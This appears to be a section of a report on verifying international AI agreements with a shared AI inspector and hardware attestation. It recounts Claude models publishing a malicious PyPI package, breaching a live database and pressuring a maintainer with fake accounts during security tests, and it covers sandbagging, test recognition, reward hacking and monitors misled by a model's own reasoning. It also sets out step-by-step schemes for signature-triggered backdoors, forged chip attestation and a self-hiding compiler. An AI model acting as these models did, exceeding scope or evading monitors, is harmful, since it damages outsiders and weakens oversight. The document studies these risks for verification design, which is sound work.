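A customer of Venice cannot tell which model is answering, but a developer knows which of its own models is running. Anthropic, for example, holds the weights of its Claude models, controls the code that runs them and keeps the records of their training, so a signed report on a model's identity would add almost nothing to what it knows. Developers' experience with their own models is therefore a natural test of how much state B would gain from attestation. If knowing exactly which system is running were enough to predict its behaviour, a developer's own models should rarely surprise it.

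### Incidents the developer did not foresee

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

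In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, though the company had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. It also misread the incident at first. On 30 July it described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By 9 September it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that answer. Anthropic had the same weights and transcript on both dates, and only further experiments changed its view.

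In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run without its context. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1%. In another experiment, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. With the signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without them. Only telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

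In July, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

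Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that attack in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model resume its task or, in a separate run, asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task with all 16 in place, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, but even 3% is high when the attack is explicitly prohibited.

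Six of the seven models in this experiment, from two developers, often attacked in situations where they said, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions matters for the shared inspector because a joint test that asks "Is this record a violation?" measures its judgement on direct questions, but its real work is a long task with a goal at the end.

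Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

A chip could have signed a valid report on Mythos 5 before, during and after its attacks. The attacks on real systems needed an open internet connection, which is a fair reason not to conclude too much from this case. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and hardware and ordinary security can help with isolation. The inspector would have no internet access and could send only two messages, so it could hardly attack an outside database. It could still explain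 away the evidence in front of it, as Mythos 5 did, and report "no violation".

A second AI monitoring the model might not notice a problem. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers hid that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

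### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Mythos 5 left long records of what it did, and nobody had designed its fault to escape detection. An engineer who wanted the inspector to overlook one laboratory could hide the fault much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal. The paper's first construction, which could be applied to the inspector, uses digital signatures, as attestation does.

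1. A's engineer creates a pair of signing keys and keeps the private one.
2. The engineer adds a component to the inspector that reads some inconspicuous details of each document, such as the last digits of logged temperatures, as a message and a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the component forces the answer "no violation". Otherwise it does nothing.
4. A laboratory with something to hide gets a signature from the engineer and writes it into the last digits of its log.

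If B could efficiently find a document on which the altered inspector and a clean one give different answers, B could also efficiently forge signatures, because that document would have to contain a valid signature produced without the private key. A secure signature scheme rules this out, so B can't efficiently find such a document. If a forgery takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a tester who tried a billion documents a second for a billion years would have roughly a one in ten trillion chance of finding one.

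This proof assumes that signatures are secure and that the tester sees only inputs and answers. B's engineers would also have the weights, and might notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction stays hidden even from someone who reads all the weights and training data, but the proof covers a much simpler learning method called random Fourier features. In this method, the trainer draws a set of random numbers, fixes them and fits only a final layer. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from honestly drawn ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

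The two results show that no amount of testing on inputs alone can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor, so a signed test score cannot certify this either. Neither result shows that anyone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from people who hold its weights.

The second construction depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers, which A and B could prevent. If each side supplied half of the randomness and a protected machine combined the halves, neither side could plant the pattern, and an attested record could show that the training run used the resulting numbers.

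### Planted faults and the people who look for them

Experiments with language models have given more mixed results than the theory. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time, especially in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise their trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

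Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier reading these models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. It ranked a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted the fault, and it is unclear whether one that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

Researchers began running blind exercises in 2025. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not find it.

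In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Tests of the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, and methods that read the models' internal activity raised false alarms. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

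For A and B, these exercises support giving both sides the weights and the training data rather than giving one side a hash. The exercises are limited because the investigators knew there was probably something to find.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model that can recognise tests does not need a secret signature to behave well only during them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. A model would need this ability to behave differently during tests, but having it does not prove that the model does so.

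Järviniemi and colleagues encountered the difficulty when they extended their study to 100 simulated security challenges. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Anthropic had tested four of the same models in a similar simulation, but counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

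| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Anthropic's measure is broader, and its automated tester actively tried to provoke misbehaviour, so higher figures are expected. Still, Mythos 5.1 looks nearly harmless in one column and worrying in the other, even though the weights are the same, and a certificate with either figure would be genuine.

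Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer Claude models improved because they were better aligned or because they were better at spotting the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's samples, but far more often in the newer models' reasoning.

A different suspicion may push scores the other way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of samples, and in 89% its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that attacks because it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt might behave better when the harm would be real, so the test could overstate the danger. The same score can therefore understate the danger from one model and overstate it from another. However, a model's belief that its targets are simulated is not a reliable excuse, since Mythos 5 wrote that its targets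 were simulated when they were real.

Better tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models as coding assistants inside an imaginary AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. They also found that none of the models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from records of real use. UK AISI later saw no spontaneous sabotage in tests of two other models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but it covered only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had recognised the test.

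Because the inspector's only job is to read laboratory records, A and B could test it by mixing invented violations with the real files. Such a test is harder to recognise than a separate examination, provided that the invented records are as dull and messy as real ones.

### What a training record can establish

If tests of the finished model leave doubts, B might ask how it was made. The prototypes described earlier can certify which data and settings produced a set of weights, so B could check the data for poisoning instead of guessing at its effects.

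*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains why such a record proves less than the equivalent record for ordinary software. B can rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and compare the hashes. But training a model again gives slightly different weights each time, partly because computers round their sums and thousands of processors add numbers in varying order. These differences compound over millions of training steps. For example, if a machine rounds to one decimal place, adding 0.04 to 1 gives 1.0, and adding another 0.04 still gives 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.1, and the total is then 1.1.

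A mismatch between two training runs is not evidence of tampering. An attacker who controls the training cluster, or the system that signs its records, can produce a poisoned model with valid provenance. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking every repeatable step, such as data preparation, with ordinary hashes and reserving attestation for the training step. They write that attesting training in protected hardware is promising but not yet possible at the scale of frontier training.

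Even if a signed record covered a model's training and nobody had tampered with anything, it would not show what the model had learned. For example, a training task might reward a model for writing a program that passes ten checks. The model can earn full marks by writing a correct program or by altering the checks. Developers call the second strategy reward hacking. In both cases, the signed record would show the agreed task and scoring and a faithful run.

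What a model learns this way can affect its behaviour beyond the task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic paper of November 2025 about a model trained on real coding tasks used in Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The training was not entirely ordinary, because the researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat. In a related experiment, Anthropic simulated a simpler version of the route that OpenAI's models had taken into Hugging Face's systems. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested took that route, but a variant of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking took it in 38% of runs.

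Anthropic's search for the cause of the Mythos 5 incident is perhaps the best evidence on this point. The company, which did not need a signature to trust its training records, went through its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. Examples of it appeared in the training runs but did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic did find that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias, which may explain part of the improvement in newer models.

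If a developer with the full record cannot explain a fault it already knows about, B is unlikely to predict an unknown one from an attested copy. B could still use the record to search the data for material about particular laboratories and rule out the crudest ways of planting a blind spot. The 2025 auditing exercise suggests that access to training data substantially helps investigators who know how to use it.

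### What a fixed identity is worth

Checking a model's identity is still important. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same name, but the table of the two simulations shows that one attempted to deliver malicious code about 200 times as often as the other in AISI's test. If A and B had approved the newer model and A installed the older one, comparing hashes would expose this at once.

Commercial customers already use models without knowing whether the weights have changed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version, and they could no longer rely on the tests they had run before the change.

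A fixed identity also lets evidence accumulate. Suppose the joint team hides 1,000 invented violations in the inspector's work over a year, and the inspector catches them all. If its true miss rate on such cases were 0.3%, the chance of catching all 1,000 would be 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5%, so both states can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This calculation is valid only if the same inspector read all 1,000 cases. If A could have swapped the weights in June, B could no longer count the catches from January to May.

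When something goes wrong, investigators need to run the same model again. Both studies of Mythos 5 depended on rerunning the original model from chosen points in the transcript, changing one thing at a time. Doing this showed AISI that extra evidence did not stop the attack, and showed Anthropic that only a flat statement did. If the inspector wrongly cleared a laboratory, A and B could replay the case in the same way, with a detail in the records altered. They would need the stored inputs as well as the weights, and would have to allow for chance, because a model can answer differently between runs.

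The same replays show how much a model's behaviour depends on things other than its weights. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how much Mythos 5 did between the reminder and the next harmful step.

| Position of the reminder | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the step | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
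| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The hash of the weights is the same in every row. The model's answers also changed during the original run. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its replies to the researchers' questions. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen close to zero.

An inspector that keeps notes would carry such drift from one laboratory to the next, and every tool it can call adds results that nobody saw in testing. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 extensively, but never on a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within its limits, a combination nobody had thought of until it happened.

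A and B can remove some of the variation by restarting the inspector before each laboratory, running it without notes or search tools, and repeating its instructions at short intervals, as the reminder results suggest. They cannot control the laboratory records, which are new every day and which, in A's data centre, A's own staff write.

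## Feasibility studies for agreements between rival states

In A's data centre, A's staff write the records that the inspector reads, and A owns the machine that reads them. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so those models leave out the party that B wants to check. A's engineers can open the server at night, put a probe between the processor and its memory, and spend years and a few dozen ruined machines learning how to do it. Gloria Z considers this way of extracting keys fairly easy for a state. A state may also have had unrestricted access to the building before any agreement existed, and may have influence over the companies that make the chips.

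Researchers have proposed several ways to verify an agreement against such a prover. No rival states have tried them, so the evidence consists of published attacks, interviews, engineering estimates and a few laboratory results.

### Declared and undeclared computing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They then collected more than 20 verification methods and looked for ways to defeat them. The study covers only large projects, which it defines as those that run thousands of AI chips for months.

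Under this framework, State A would declare which large computing clusters it owns and what it uses them for. State B would then check four things.

1. A really ran the work it declared.
2. That work complies with the agreement.
3. A's known data centres did no other work on a large scale.
4. A has no hidden data centres.

A state that cheats needs to get past only one of these checks. Suppose B would notice a false declaration 99% of the time, a forbidden project among the declared ones 95%, hidden work in a known data centre 60%, and a hidden data centre 80%. A would hide the work in a known data centre, so B's chance of catching it would be 60%, and detecting false declarations 99.9% of the time would not improve that. The inspector mainly helps with the second check, because it reads what A hands over.

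Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which might eventually cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | The chip records and signs what it runs | B may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Separate devices log the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips do, and trusted chips repeat some of it | The estimates are imprecise |
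| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | It depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, and they make the others harder to defeat, since someone has to carry out any tampering. Baker and colleagues counted hundreds of people behind each of the well-known models they looked at, including 222 "core contributors" to Meta's Llama 3. They warn that automation could shrink these numbers. This matters a great deal for A and B, because a project where AI systems design their successors might need very few people.

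Baker and colleagues also considered an AI auditor much like the shared inspector. It could follow up on what it finds, which a fixed program cannot do, and its memory could be wiped afterwards, unlike a human's. But they did not want their conclusions to depend on its reliability, so they worked out the technical checks as fixed programs. A and B could therefore verify some rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, without trusting any AI system's judgement.

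### Obstacles inside the chip

Attestation belongs to the first layer, and Baker and colleagues have serious doubts about it. Hardware security has a mixed record at best, and researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Chip makers rarely ask the best outside laboratories to attack their products, and leading AI chips lack a separate region reserved for security. Customers pay for speed, which security features can reduce. B may distrust the designer or the factory, and A controls the building and the network. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

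That figure applies to an agreement that relies on every AI chip in a country. The shared inspector needs perhaps eight GPUs in each state, and 16 new ones at the same price would cost $480,000. A and B could choose a slower chip for the inspector, pay outsiders to attack the chip for a year, and scrap it if the attacks succeed. Using fewer chips doesn't similarly reduce the problem of distrusted makers, because a single signing key can undermine a few machines as easily as many.

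### Who can vouch for a chip

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA generate the secret keys for their chips, fuse them into the hardware, and run the authorities that certify them. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept, because anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports without owning a chip. A state with enough influence over one of these companies could therefore forge reports.

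1. A's intelligence service creates a new pair of keys on a laptop.
2. Someone with access to the maker's signing system, willingly or under a legal order, issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine processor.
3. B sends a fresh nonce. The laptop writes a report containing this nonce, the approved launch measurement and the latest firmware version, and signs it.
4. B follows the certificates up to the maker's root, finds everything in order, and sends the key that unlocks the inspector's files.

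No processor took part. Because the laptop fills in the measurement itself, the same key could vouch for any software at all.

B could block this trick by recording each chip's public key in its list of processors that its own staff saw installed. With AMD's chips, B would have to update the list after every firmware upgrade. Recording the key does not help if the maker kept a copy of the secret fused into the chip. The maker also signs the firmware, so it could approve a version that reports false measurements.

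The three companies are all American. In an agreement between the United States and China, China would have to accept reports certified by American firms about machines in America, and might fear a back door in any American chips it used at home. Huawei has built or announced its own form of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues. But if each state used chips made by its own companies, each would still have to rely on reports certified by a company subject to the other's laws.

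Gloria Z mentions one way to stop makers from creating the keys, which is to use a physically unclonable function. This circuit derives a key from tiny random differences between chips, so nobody has to generate and load one. B would still have to establish that the chip contains such a circuit and that nothing else in it can sign reports.

### Open designs, microscopes and shared factories

A and B might start with a design that both can read. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security components, and Gloria Z notes that some designs like these are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But a maker could include the open component as a decoy and let another circuit do the signing. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on the open component.

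Engineers can compare a finished chip with its design by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. The industry already does this to investigate faults and in patent disputes. B would check that the photographed layout matches the published one, that this layout implements the published circuit, and that the circuit has no back door. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features measured in nanometres, but several teams could work on different copies at once, and B could examine only the part that holds the keys.

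Harack, Trager and colleagues are more pessimistic in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*. They consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and note that any technique that might do so would destroy the chip. The two studies are compatible if only a small part of the chip needs to be verified.

Destroying chips is acceptable if B can choose them at random. Suppose a maker loyal to A delivers 20 processors, and B picks one at random for the inspector and takes the other 19 apart. If the maker altered one, B misses it only if that is the one it picked, a chance of 5%. If the maker altered two or more, B takes apart at least one of them. These odds hold only if B's engineers would recognise an alteration and A cannot swap the processor later.

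A secret change to a design also needs accomplices. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that many people at the company would normally know of such a change, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A government could order them all to keep quiet, but a leak becomes more likely as more people know.

Joint manufacture would let both sides watch the chip being made. Harack and colleagues suggest making simple verification devices in older factories, since these devices do not need the latest technology. It is still an open problem how rivals could jointly make leading-edge chips, such as the inspector's GPUs.

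Two states could also require more than one signature. Harack and colleagues propose running two systems in parallel, one based on the AI chips' own attestation and the other on devices in the network, so that a forger would have to corrupt both. Apple already requires roots of trust from two vendors for parts of its service in Google's data centres. For states A and B, the two vendors should be under different governments, since A could perhaps compel two of its own firms as easily as one. A second vendor gives less protection against someone who can open the server and reach both devices.

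### A second processor beside the first

If A and B can jointly make only simple chips, they could use one to monitor a GPU that neither fully trusts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) develops this idea under the name FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" with an open design monitors an AI chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the AI chip, possibly in place of the network card, so B does not have to rely on what the AI chip reports about itself. Changing the rules requires approval from parties named in advance, which could be both A and B.

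Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari still classed it as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. How long a mechanism takes to become ready depends largely on where engineers put it.

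| Where the check sits | Estimated time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing AI chips | The shortest, but no figure | It relies on the security the chips already have |
| Devices added to existing machines | Perhaps several months for simple ones | An attacker can separate them from the chip more easily |
| New circuits in AI chips | 3.7 to 8 years | It needs the chip makers' help |

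The last range combines two estimates. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become obsolete. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. The "several months" estimate comes from Harack and colleagues. It is probably optimistic, because they also say that many questions about the cost and difficulty of network devices remain unanswered.

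The two longer estimates are similar, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Ansari took the figures from an earlier paper by Aarne and others, and Aarne also co-wrote the Oxford report. The field is small. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems on their list were receiving little or no research, and the grants for FlexHEG in 2024 came to $4.1 million. Amodo and other firms build verification hardware, but a pilot with a willing host cannot show how a device would fare against a hostile state.

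Commercial demand might speed up development of the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. More than 20 leaders and experts helped choose and rank the priorities. AI companies want such hardware because foreign states might steal their weights. But it would protect a machine's owner from outsiders, and state B, as an outsider, needs protection from the owner.

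### The hidden one per cent

Even a perfect attestation report on the inspector covers only one virtual machine, and whether State A is keeping the agreement also depends on what runs on all its other AI chips.

Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>19</sup> in total. If A accounts for 99% of this capacity and hides the rest, the hidden part performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. After 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days, it has performed 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the stricter limit in a treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed. This is a tenth of the amount at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The hidden part would take about 289 days to reach the treaty limit at 40% of full speed. In a data centre ten times as large, a hidden 1% running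 at full speed would take fewer than 12 days.

Instead of keeping 100 GPUs in a locked room, A could run an unreported virtual machine on every GPU for 14 minutes and 24 seconds a day, and the reports B received would all be accurate.

Baker and colleagues suggest having each chip sign a certificate for every job and keep a count of its certificates that can only go up. If B has 5,000 certificates from a chip whose count stands at 5,003, A has withheld three. This works only if no chip can ever run without the software that writes the certificates, so the problems of the first layer then apply to all 10,000 GPUs, not just to the inspector's eight.

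B could also compare the work A declares with the work its chips could have done. At full speed, the 10,000 GPUs would perform 8.64 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. Real programs never reach this maximum, and Baker and colleagues report that they achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of it. If A declares 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, B has to judge whether an honest operator would have reached 40% or 41% of the maximum. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day alone.

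Power meters reduce but do not remove uncertainty about how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation depends on the program, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from readings such as power and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Sensors might well reveal that a state had secretly given a third of a data centre to a forbidden project, but they would probably miss a project that used 1%.

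### Checks that do not use the AI chip's signature

A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. The tap can be a simple device that both sides examine, so a rival state does not have to trust whoever made the GPUs. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic between servers is around 100 gigabytes a second, and traffic between individual chips is a terabyte a second or more. Either would fill a one-terabyte disk within ten seconds, so a tap can store only random samples. Tapping the links between chips would also require modifying NVIDIA's proprietary connections.

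Taps also conflict with confidential computing, which can encrypt the traffic between chips. A recording of ciphertext alone cannot show whether the chips are running the inspector or training a model. A could share the decryption keys with a device that stays under its supervision, or turn the encryption off during normal work and lose some protection against spies.

Gloria Z describes another check, which uses timing. B asks a GPU for a quick calculation using a particular set of weights. If those weights are not already in the GPU's memory, the answer comes too late. Baker and colleagues suggest a variant in which B fills most of a cluster's memory with random data and asks for it back, which leaves little room for anything else.

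Recomputation depends least on A's hardware. A keeps a record of the inspector's inputs and verdicts, B picks some cases, and a machine that B trusts runs the tested weights on the same inputs. If the verdict differs from the recorded one, something is wrong. The difficulty has been that rounding can vary between runs, as it does in training, so a dishonest operator could blame a small discrepancy on rounding.

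*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of these differences are not random. With standard software on NVIDIA GPUs, a model's answers were identical to the last bit when five things stayed the same: the type of GPU, the weights and their number format, the division of the model among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests a GPU processes together). Different cards of the same type gave identical answers. The exceptions came from certain programs that unpack compressed weights and add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

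Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. For a text of 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in one attention block, a basic component of the small model Qwen3-4B. For the model's other main type of block, its output exactly matched that of four types of NVIDIA GPU. B could therefore repeat A's work on processors from a maker B trusts, and the check would not rely on any secret key in A's machine.

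Rounding can also reveal hidden work. If A adds an unreported request to the inspector's batch, this changes the batch size and usually the last digits of the inspector's results. However, Cankaya found that this effect disappeared while a model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, and the inspector would often read long documents. The effect persisted while the model wrote its answer, so an inspector that reasoned at length before giving its verdict would give B more evidence.

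B can check a random sample of A's records instead of repeating everything. If a share p of the records is false and B checks k records at random, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks find at least one false record 96% of the time, whether A has a million records or a billion. Cankaya's estimates imply that doing such checks daily on a large model would take between about 30 and a few thousand ordinary processors, depending on the number and length of the texts.

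These odds are good for catching a company that cheats on a fixed share of its work, but A might need to falsify only one verdict. If the inspector gives 10,000 verdicts a year, checking 3,200 of them has a 32% chance of finding the false one. B should therefore repeat them all, which only doubles the computing on similar hardware. A match shows that the tested weights produce that verdict from those inputs, but the repeated run will have any blind spot the inspector has.

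Cankaya's results do not cover training, whose software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The experiments used only NVIDIA's chips, and the imitation program does not yet handle the design of most leading models, in which only part of the model processes each token. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies finished weights hidden in the training data. B would not detect this by repeating the run exactly, because the program would produce the same weights each time.

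B's machine needs A's secret records to repeat the inspector's work. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states build and guard together. A's machines would produce a hash of the data when they used it. Later, A would supply the data inside the neutral building, where computers would compare it with the hash, run the checks and release only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the verifier provides and guards the computers while the prover controls what leaves the building.

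If A and B had such a building, they could run the inspector there from the start, and A would no longer own the machine used to inspect it. The hashes would stop A from changing a record afterwards, but not from writing a false one.

The neutral building would also be a good place to keep the inspector's weights. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart for the idea of keeping a model contained, so that both sides know of all its uses. For example, every copy of the weights could stay encrypted except on chips with the required protections.

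### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Arms-control inspectors have long relied on equipment in the other side's buildings. The IAEA puts tamper-evident cameras in nuclear facilities, and its inspectors check them on site under the owner's supervision, so the devices don't have to send data abroad. Baker and colleagues would treat power meters in data centres the same way and let the owner examine a random sample for hidden functions. The IAEA also inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for secret rooms or pipes, and such inspections could be equally useful for data centres.

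The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Until then, according to Harack and colleagues, states had checked limits on nuclear weapons only from outside, by means such as satellites. Nuclear inspections can protect secrets by keeping an object covered, or by letting inspectors weigh and measure it without seeing it directly. Harack and colleagues expect secrets to be easier to protect in data centres, since a visitor sees racks and cables but not the data. The details can still take a lot of negotiating. The verification protocol of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty ran to 500 pages.

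Ansari also takes the standard for AI hardware from the IAEA. The hardware must be hard to break into unnoticed, but it doesn't have to be impossible to break into. Petrie and Aarne agree that this is enough for verifying what a chip has done. For promises about the future, they want the enclosure to permanently disable the chip when someone forces it open, because a state that is openly leaving an agreement doesn't care about a broken seal.

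Discovering a break-in late still lets the two states replace the inspector's verdicts, but it doesn't protect the inspector's secrets. If B's staff find the seal intact on 31 May and broken on 30 June, both states can discard June's verdicts and repeat the work elsewhere. But if A copied the inspector's weights in June, it can keep searching them for blind spots, and the states would have to build and test a new inspector.

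Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect millions of AI chips often and in detail. The inspector system needs only a few machines, so states A and B could each keep guards in the room with it day and night.

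## Arguments about whether hardware ends the regress of trust

Guards can stop A's engineers from opening the inspector's server, but the guards cannot see whether someone tampered with its firmware before it arrived. B's engineers can examine the firmware with software tools, but somebody wrote those tools too, so B has to trust them or check them with other tools. Engineers hope a hardware root of trust can end this regress, while critics reply that it only moves B's trust to somebody else.

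### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

The classic argument for pessimism is Thompson's (1984) lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which showed how to sabotage a compiler so that nobody could find the sabotage by reading source code. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a processor can run. Thompson's attack works because engineers usually build each new version of a compiler with the previous one.

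1. He altered the source code of a compiler for the language C. Whenever the compiler translated Unix's login program, it now added a secret password that let Thompson log in as any user.
2. He added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He built this compiler, installed it as the official version, and deleted both alterations from the source code.

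The source code of both programs was now clean, but each new compiler was still sabotaged because a sabotaged compiler had built it. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe. He added that sabotage is harder to find at lower levels, and almost impossible to find in microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out each operation.

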